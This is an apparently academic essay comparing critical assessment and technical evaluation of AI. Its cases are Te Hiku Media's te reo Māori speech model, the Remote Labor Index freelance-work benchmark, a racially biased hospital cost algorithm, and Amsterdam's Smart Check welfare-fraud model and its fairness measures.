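Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein look for unfairness earlier, in who designs a system and whose problems its makers notice. Their book *Data Feminism* (2020) sets out seven principles for people who work with data: analyse how power operates, challenge unequal power, question binaries and hierarchies, value knowledge from emotion and bodily experience, consider context, combine many perspectives, and show whose labour the work depends on. Their feminism is "intersectional", meaning it considers how gender combines with race, class and other sources of advantage.

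In the mechanism they propose, well-resourced institutions decide which data are worth collecting, and these choices limit what anyone can study or build. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) repeats one of their examples. Companies have a financial reason to gather data about pregnant women but not about women who die from complications, so figures on maternal deaths are poor and the problem is easy to overlook.

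*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) applies the principles to machine learning and gives more weight to corporate power than the book did. It suggests two more principles, on environmental impact and consent. It also calls AI models "status quo machines", because they learn from an unequal past and tend to produce output from the middle of a probability distribution, whereas feminists often learn more from outliers. This is too strong as a general claim, since developers can change both the training data and how a model selects words, but something close to it happened at Te Hiku.

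In the far north, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h". They say *whakarongo* ("to listen") as "hakarongo" but spell it with "wh", and Te Hiku's model had always handled this. The team then trained a new version because the old one dropped text when a second person began to speak. The new version had a better word error rate, but Te Hiku's language specialists noticed that it sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which is gibberish.

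An average error rate can hide worse performance for one group. Suppose a new model corrects 200 errors in a 10,000-word test but makes 50 new ones, all in the speech of northerners. The error rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, but the model now works less well for the northerners, who own it.

Leoni and colleagues held the model back. They were willing to tolerate another new error, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical in the affected sentences. They suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". Adding about 90 hours of regionally varied speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages solved the problem, and the error rate fell further. Because they added both at once, their account does not show which one worked.

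Data feminism adds the questions of whose experience a system's makers left out and who had the standing to object. At Te Hiku, the people who could hear the fault could also stop the release. Klein and D'Ignazio describe a similar case, in which D'Ignazio and activists in the Americas built a classifier to find news reports of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. The activists refused full automation, partly because they saw reading about each woman as a way to honour her memory.

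Klein and D'Ignazio see limits to both participation and collecting more data. Consultation can come too late to change anything, and they warn of a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who have the most to gain from being counted are also those whom counting puts in most danger. The principles help a team raise such questions more than they help settle them. For example, they give no rule for how many errors in a regional dialect a team should accept in exchange for a more accurate model overall.

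### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Taylor's three pillars mostly protect individuals, whereas Indigenous data sovereignty gives authority to peoples. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an assertion of Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in data about them, their territories and their ways of life. The paper bases this claim on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Governments and institutions outside these communities hold most of the data about them, so Indigenous data sovereignty works by transferring decisions about the data to the communities.

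Indigenous scholars and their allies drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in 2018. They wanted to complement the FAIR principles, widely used by scientists, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE addresses whom the data affects and what it is used for. The table compares each CARE principle with Te Hiku's practice.

| Principle | What it asks for | At Te Hiku Media |
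|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data should help Indigenous peoples develop, govern themselves and get fair outcomes | Tools for transcribing te reo and practising its pronunciation |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples should set the rules, even for data that others hold | Five iwi own the organisation, and its licence limits reuse |
| Responsibility | Users of the data should build respectful relationships, skills and languages | Nine of the 11 people on the data science project are Indigenous |
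| Ethics | Indigenous peoples should judge benefits, harms and future uses | Language specialists can delay a model that fails a dialect |

Whisper might satisfy part of the first principle, since Māori developers can use it for free. It does badly on authority to control, because OpenAI did not say who had approved the use of Māori speech. After OpenAI released the model for anyone to adapt, nobody could review each new use.

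The framework thus adds the question of who has the authority to decide, and on whose behalf, and the answer is often unclear. Carroll and colleagues' definition of Indigenous data includes information about lands and skies, and about non-Indigenous people living in the communities concerned. Read literally, it could cover a weather record, which several peoples might claim.

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, faced a narrower version of the problem after making a synthetic voice from one woman's recordings. Instead of publishing the model, he began talks with the three iwi she belongs to, according to the IEEE Spectrum article. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, by contrast, anyone who submits a recording to its transcription service remains the recording's guardian.

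Keeping control of data also costs money. In his slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona notes that a tribunal accepted in 1986 that te reo was a *taonga*, or treasure, and that a later Māori claim to radio spectrum, under the country's founding treaty, helped to pay for the speech research. He puts total funding at $15 million, and the government is paying for a seven-year project that began in 2020. Speakers of many other minority languages have no treaty to invoke. Te Hiku hopes to help some of them with its Papa Reo platform. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that smaller communities could use it to build their own tools and keep control of their data.

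Keeping control of recordings may also mean worse service from the largest companies. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complained to Scoop that global companies' tools still pronounce te reo poorly and that no proficient speakers help to make them. Companies that cannot use Te Hiku's recordings will find this harder to fix. They could partner with Te Hiku, but they would have to accept limits on what they could do with the recordings, because Te Hiku's licence covers all its work with outside organisations, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology.

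### Joining economics with culture

Scholars have recently tried to combine the study of who owns AI with the study of what people do with it. Pieter Verdegem and Jian Xiao propose this in an article on hype, resistance and inequality, summarised in CAMRI's *Pieter Verdegem publishes new article on critical AI research in Sociology Compass* (2026). They would use political economy to study the concentration of power in large technology companies, and cultural studies to study how individuals and communities negotiate with those companies or resist them. Klein and D'Ignazio have similarly added an analysis of capitalism to their feminist principles.

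Te Hiku's decision about Whisper shows why one approach may not be enough. Political economy can explain why OpenAI could afford to gather 680,000 hours of audio and give the model away, while a tribal radio station had to ask volunteers to read phrases. On economic grounds alone, Te Hiku should have welcomed a free model that it had improved, but it turned the model down because its staff cared how OpenAI had obtained the voices.

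## How critical assessment differs from technical evaluation

Technical evaluation means measuring a model or system against defined tasks, metrics or tests. Critical assessment means examining how people made a system, how others use it and whose interests it serves. For example, Te Hiku's engineers could count Whisper's mistakes in te reo Māori, but they could not determine from an error rate whether OpenAI had a right to the recordings. The Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI can do freelance jobs, is useful for comparing the two approaches because its makers tried hard to make the tasks realistic.

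### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can do on their own. An agent is a model that can operate software and take many steps towards a goal. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and discarded many unsuitable ones, which left 240.

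Each project consists of a written brief, its accompanying files and a professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another asks for plans and pictures of a redesigned apartment. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200, so a few large projects pull the averages up.

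The agent gets the brief and the files and completes the project without asking questions. Three graders then compare its work with the professional's version. A project passes if most of them think the agent's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The team had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

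The graders agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, barely more than chance would produce. Almost all the work failed, and two graders who each passed a random 3 per cent of it would agree 94.2 per cent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The team had better evidence that the grading was reliable, because it rechecked every pass, and two members regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found no good work that the graders had failed. But a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of up to 5.8 per cent, more than twice the best score at the time.

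### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last score is from Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, sampling error would put the true figure between about 35 and 47 per cent, and could not explain a rise of almost 39 points.

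Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents usually had an hour for each project. By the time of Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The score therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget. But *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored only 4 per cent with the longer time limits and additional software already in place, so those two changes alone evidently did little to raise the score.

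The Center also tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human scores on older models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while the human graders passed 6.3 per cent. For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a convincing picture of the new bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to catch this, which AI judges still did badly. The Center published the judge's failure and kept its human graders.

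A score of 41.3 per cent means that graders judged the agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's on about two in five of these projects. Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful in practice as their scores rise, but point out that each brief contains everything the agent needs, whereas clients usually explain what they want over several conversations. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that depends on such conversations, along with teamwork, physical work and anything that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. The index can therefore overstate or understate how much freelance work agents can do.

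Another employer's standard can give a very different result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from daily work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### What a critical assessment would ask

A critical scholar looking at the same agents might start with the freelancers who supplied the projects. They received an average of $41 per project. Clients had usually paid for the work already, so this was easy money, but a critic can worry about its effect on the sellers, who were helping to build a measure of how well machines could replace them. An evaluator can worry about the same payment because of its effect on the data. Brand and Burnham, for example, wonder whether low pay gave people too little incentive to supply realistic tasks.

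The critic would then ask what happens to people who do this kind of work for a living. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets, so some freelancers may be gaining while others lose. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding.

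Siddiq and Zhang's data end when the best published agents were still failing about 24 out of 25 projects on the index. The market had changed well before agents could do whole projects of this kind. Clients may have been using chatbots for parts of a job, or for the writing tasks that the index leaves out. The automation rate would therefore have been a late warning of trouble for freelancers.

Other questions concern responsibility and power. If a builder relies on a fake picture of a bathroom, does the client, the platform or the AI company pay for the mistake? Who checks the agents' work, and at what rate? Did the people whose drawings and animations trained the model agree to it? The table compares the two approaches.

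| | Technical evaluation | Critical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | A model with its tools, on a given date | The system together with the clients, workers, platforms and companies around it |
| Evidence | Graded results on a fixed set of tasks | Interviews, fieldwork, contracts, company documents, market data |
| Standard of success | Set in advance, such as work a reasonable client would accept | Depends on the framework, such as whether people share in the benefits and can refuse |
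| Treatment of context | Held constant or removed, so that scores are comparable | Part of what the researcher is trying to explain |
| What would count as being wrong | Graders misjudge the work, answers leak into the training data, or the score fails to predict results on similar tasks | Records contradict the account, another explanation fits better, or an expected harm does not occur |

The bottom row applies only to factual claims. A critic may also say that an arrangement is unjust, and someone could accept every fact and still disagree. Evaluators make value judgements too, usually when they choose the standard of success. For example, the standard of what a reasonable client would accept favours the buyer, and a freelancers' union might have chosen a different one.

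### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists manage complicated systems through abstraction. They treat part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues, describes five traps that engineers can fall into when they do this with social problems, even if they design their machine learning to be fair. Two of the researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, are computer scientists who had also worked on the urn model of policing, so the criticism came partly from inside the profession. Courts provide convenient examples of all five traps.

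The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson later found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. A test of the score alone would have missed this, because the judges made the decisions.

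Engineers fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool to a setting it does not suit. Suppose engineers train a model to predict missed court dates using data from a city with good public transport. In a rural county, people may miss court because there is no bus, and the training data contains no cases like that.

The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. A court could use a score with equal error rates for every racial group and still treat a defendant unfairly by refusing to let them see or challenge the score. Fairness in a trial depends partly on procedure, which error rates do not measure.

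New technology also changes the people who use it, and overlooking this is the *ripple effect trap*. Judges weigh many things besides risk, such as a defendant's family and the chance of reform. Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported in 2021 that people who saw a risk score in an online experiment gave more weight to risk in their decisions. So a score can change how people weigh risk against other factors, as well as how accurately they estimate it.

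Finally, the *solutionism trap* is the assumption that the answer must be technology. A study published in 2020 found that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates for minor offences in New York City by about 13 per cent. Predicting who will miss court, however accurately, does not itself get anyone to attend.

Evaluators can test for some of these traps with their usual methods, such as rerunning a model on records from a new county or randomising which judges see a score. They can't test for the formalism trap this way, because no experiment can show what fairness ought to mean. The framing trap has no stopping point, because every model leaves something out, and a team that tried to include the judges, the buses, the housing market and the legislature would never finish. Selbst and colleagues reasonably offer the traps as things to check before building, but their list doesn't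 specify how much of the surroundings is enough.

### Measuring stereotyping

Social scientists have long had to measure things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same problem and should borrow the same methods. The central idea is construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. They adapt a framework from political science with four levels, which for stereotyping would be:

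1. The *background concept*: everything people mean by stereotyping, including meanings that conflict.
2. The *systematized concept*: an explicit definition that connects stereotyping to something researchers can observe.
3. The *measurement instruments*: the instructions for human annotators, the classifiers and the scoring rules.
4. The *measurements*: the scores themselves.

Suppose a team asks an assistant for 100 short stories about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 95 of them. In the country concerned, 88 per cent of nurses are women. If the team defines stereotyping as any departure from equal numbers, the assistant is off by 45 percentage points. If the team defines it as exaggerating a real difference, the assistant is off by 7. Asking for another 10,000 stories would make either figure more precise, but it would not help the team choose between the two definitions.

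Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only broadly. The online workers who helped make them had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. The resulting scores may mix several concepts in unknown proportions.

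Writing the definition separately also lets more people take part, because a nurse, for example, can object to a definition far more easily than to a classifier's code. Wallach and colleagues compare this with Kowalski's separation of an algorithm's logic from its control, which he thought would make programs easier to correct.

Once a team has its scores, it should check them in seven ways. The table gives examples of these checks, using the stories about nurses.

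| Kind of validity | What to check |
|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? A colleague might notice that some stories never mention the nurse's gender. |
| Content | Does the definition cover what matters, and do the instruments follow it? Nurses might care more about being shown as obedient. |
| Convergent | Do human readers and a trained classifier give similar scores? |
| Discriminant | Is the score separate from related things, such as hostility? A flattering story can still stereotype. |
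| Predictive | Can the scores predict something outside the definition, such as whether the user's request named a social group? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out something already known, such as that stereotyped text is a common cause of complaints? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? To improve its score, a developer might stop the assistant from mentioning gender at all. |

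Content validity depends partly on how a team combines its figures. If the assistant overstates the share of women among nurses by 7 percentage points and understates it among engineers by 7, the average error is zero, and the assistant gets a perfect score even though it stereotypes both jobs.

The framework does not specify how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues call this one of the hardest parts and say only that the standard should be higher when more is at stake. They also warn that better measurements do not automatically lead to better policy. The framework is good at separating disputes about a definition from errors in applying it, which critics of data often conflate.

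### When cost stood in for need

A mismatch between a concept and its measure can cause serious harm. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

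Obermeyer's team obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 a year and white patients' $4,995. An evaluator who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would have found little wrong.

The team found that among patients with scores above the 97th percentile, whom the hospital selected automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient's care cost $1,801 a year less than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. The software was trained on spending data and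 in effect counted lower spending as better health, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The team calculated that selecting equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those the hospital chose automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

To find out whether the choice of target was responsible, the team trained new models on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent in the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess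 by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

A critical scholar would recognise this study's central question of what a number stands for and who loses from that choice. But it took patient records, regression and retraining, not just suspicion of the number, to show that the choice of target caused the disparity, how large the disparity was and how much of it a new target would remove. The study also shows that a critical question can have a definite answer and lead to a repair.

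The repair has limits. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it too may understate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor. The team partly checked for this with test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which also showed Black patients in worse health at the same score. A better target would not change the reasons for the lower spending or the number of places in the programme.

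### Evaluating work that has no single right answer

Obermeyer's team could treat illness as something that exists whether or not anyone agrees about it. A poem or a funeral speech is harder to measure. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what people ask of generative AI is similarly hard to measure, and that evaluators should learn from hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret things and what makes an interpretation good. Interpreters traditionally move back and forth between a line and the whole poem, using each to understand the other.

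Kommers and colleagues name three challenges. *Situatedness* means meaning depends on context, so *Huckleberry Finn* reads differently now than in the nineteenth century. *Plurality* means several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities understand the world in different ways. *Ambiguity* means interpretations conflict, and resolving every conflict can spoil the result. For example, a translation program has to determine whether "light" refers to weight or brightness, but a poet may want both meanings.

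They draw three principles from this: evaluation should be repeated, should include people as well as machines, and should measure cultural context as well as output. Suppose a family asks an AI assistant for a funeral speech. A standard benchmark might have a grader score the speech for fluency and warmth. An evaluator who followed the three principles would ask relatives and members of the congregation how they understood the speech, record which tradition each person was speaking from, and return after the family had revised it. The evaluator would then describe whom the speech suited and why.

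The Remote Labor Index already depends on interpretation, since its graders judge logos and music as a client might. But it settles disagreements by majority vote, so a logo that two of the three graders accept counts the same as one that all three accept. Kommers and colleagues would want to know why the third grader disagreed, because the objection might come from a different and equally legitimate idea of what the logo should do.

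They concede that standard benchmarks suit tasks with one correct result, and many cultural tasks have parts like this. A funeral speech that gets the dead person's name wrong is bad in any tradition. Their comparison between interpretation and the way language models work is weaker. A model uses the surrounding words to represent each word, which resembles the back and forth of reading, but the resemblance alone does not show that the model interprets anything. They add that AI systems do not interpret as humans do. The case for asking different people what a text means to them does not depend on the comparison.

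### Agre's critical technical practice

Philip Agre wanted critics to also build things. He trained in the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s and described the experience in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997). Researchers there usually assumed that people act by making a plan and then carrying it out. In AI, a "plan" was a data structure that listed steps, but the word also kept its everyday meaning, so the theory sounded like common sense.

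Programs based on the idea struggled because they had too many sequences of actions to consider. With 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion sequences, and the world may change before the program has chosen one. Most researchers saw this as a reason to look for faster planning methods. Agre read philosophy and sociology, paid close attention to everyday routines, and came to suspect that the assumption was wrong, since people making breakfast, for example, mostly respond to what is in front of them.

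He and his colleague David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi made no plans. It reacted moment to moment and tracked things by their role in what it was doing, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin. The program gave other engineers a working alternative to examine, which an essay about the concept of planning could not have done. A game is far simpler than a kitchen, though, and the program did not prove that people act this way.

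Agre thought anyone who works like this needs a split identity, with "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique. He found the position uncomfortable because his technical colleagues often could not see what the critical reading had to do with their work. Obermeyer's team did something similar with more conventional tools when it questioned what a score meant, then trained a different model to find out what would change.

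### The evaluators' reply

Evaluators can also fairly object that critical assessments are hard to replicate. Anyone with the tasks and grading rules can rerun a benchmark, but nobody can repeat Valdivia's three months in Querétaro, because the place has changed and another researcher would meet different people. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to stop developers from training on them, so an outsider can rerun only 10. Critical researchers could also make their work easier to check, for example by publishing their interview questions and having a second person analyse the same documents.

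Comparing systems is a harder problem. A company choosing an agent can see that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the index and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent. Critics seldom ask the same questions about two systems, so a buyer who wants to know which is better for workers may find a detailed study of one and nothing about the other. Critics can reasonably say that ranking products is not their purpose, but a public authority still has to choose between products, and without comparable evidence about workers it will probably rely on the scores it has.

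The most serious complaint is that some critical claims cannot be proven wrong. If demand for freelancers falls, a critic can say that AI companies are taking their work, and if demand rises, that the companies are drawing more people into insecure jobs. A critic can avoid this by making a specific prediction beforehand, such as that freelance illustrators' median income will fall by at least a tenth within two years, and agreeing that a smaller fall would count against the theory. More specific claims are already easy to test. Masley could show that the water figure in *Empire of AI* was wrong because Hao had given a number and a source, and Hao then corrected it.

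## One system assessed both ways: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Evaluators and critics seldom look closely at the same system, but both have closely studied Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city started work on it in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam hoped to show that a public authority could use such a model fairly.

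In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for its code and documents and quickly got them. Lighthouse published its findings in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this arrangement requires trust. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the totals largely agreed with the city's unpublished reports.

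### What the city wanted and what it built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city finds no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, cited in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of the MIT Technology Review article.

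Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to refer fewer people to investigators, and wanted a larger share of those referred to have serious errors in their applications. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

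The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of known addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

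According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. A false positive is a person the model flags when there is nothing to investigate. Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on whether the evaluator counts all flags or only false positives, and on what the evaluator divides the number of false positives by.

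The first two columns of figures are Lighthouse Reports' results for the original model, and the last column shows a hypothetical adjustment. The original model flags 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. In this scenario, the city stops flagging the 80 with the lowest scores among those 530, and half of those 80 were false positives.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
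| *Statistical parity*: all flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| *False positive share*: wrongful flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| *False positive rate*: wrongful flags, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| *False discovery rate*: wrongful flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 30.4% |

The original model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth, because its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so groups should bear that burden equally. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

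The adjustment achieves the city's goal, with 137 wrongful flags per 1,000 applicants in each group, but the false positive rates still differ. The published figures imply that about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. That leaves 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, and 137 is a larger share of 403 than of 530. To equalise the false positive rates as well, the city would have to cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to about 104 per 1,000, but then the number of wrongful flags per 1,000 applicants would differ between the groups. No model can equalise both measures while the groups differ in this way, unless it makes no wrongful flags.

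The gap in false discovery rates grows from 6 to 9 percentage points. The 80 people dropped were the least certain cases, so the remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants are right more often, while those on Dutch applicants are no better than before. The adjustment narrows three gaps and widens one, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But it is mathematically impossible for the two groups to be equal on all four measures at once, so somebody has to decide which inequality to accept.

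### Reweighting the past

By the city's chosen measure, the original model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team then ran the same test on the city's caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

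To correct the model, the team changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among cases labelled as deserving investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and the label, so the model was less likely to learn to penalise features common among non-Western applicants.

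In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The team had not tried to correct anything else, and men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked the results for parents, but Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants and that reweighting widened this gap.

Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. Those claims were still in the entry in September 2025, two years after results from real applications had cast doubt on them.

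### The pilot

The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the old process had, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to have a real problem. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

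The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. A model trained on such data tends to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. For example, if exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation and 7 per cent of real applications do, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 to adjust for the lower rate among real applications gives about 0.096, or a chance of roughly 9 per cent. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold, as Lighthouse Reports points out.

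The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or different people may have applied. Chance could also explain part of the reversal. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a gap at least that wide would appear in about one in six such pilots even if the model treated men and women equally.

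*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is better supported, because they published their data and code. But Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model's choices with caseworkers' choices on the same applications.

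Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council accepted his decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

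### What counted as fraud

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Although people called it a fraud model, the label is much broader than fraud in the everyday sense. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780*, a letter to the city council, Groot Wassink explains that Dutch social security treats every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud. Someone who forgets to report a change of address can therefore count as a fraudster. He promised to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and mistakes, and to lower fines. These changes would affect what an investigation could lead to for the person investigated, without changing the model.

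The training data recorded whom caseworkers had suspected and what investigators then concluded. They contained nothing about people who had never been investigated, much as police records contain little about streets that officers do not patrol. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors. If the city had used it to select any of the 3,400 training cases, those factors could have influenced the new model even though its designers had removed them.

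The same labels affect the fairness measures. If investigators wrongly upheld a tenth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants that the city counted as correct, or about 35 people in every 1,000, the true false positive share would be about 21 per cent instead of 17.7. The evaluators relied on the investigators' conclusions, so their test could not reveal this error.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) generalizes from such problems, arguing that governments have no reliable record of who has committed fraud and use unintended errors in applications as a substitute. This is a good objection to calling Smart Check a fraud detector. It has less force against the city's stated purpose, because an innocent mistake can also leave someone in debt. But the pilot's four goals were to detect errors, cut false positives, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain, and meeting them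 would not have shown whether fewer people ended up in debt.

### What the applicants' council objected to

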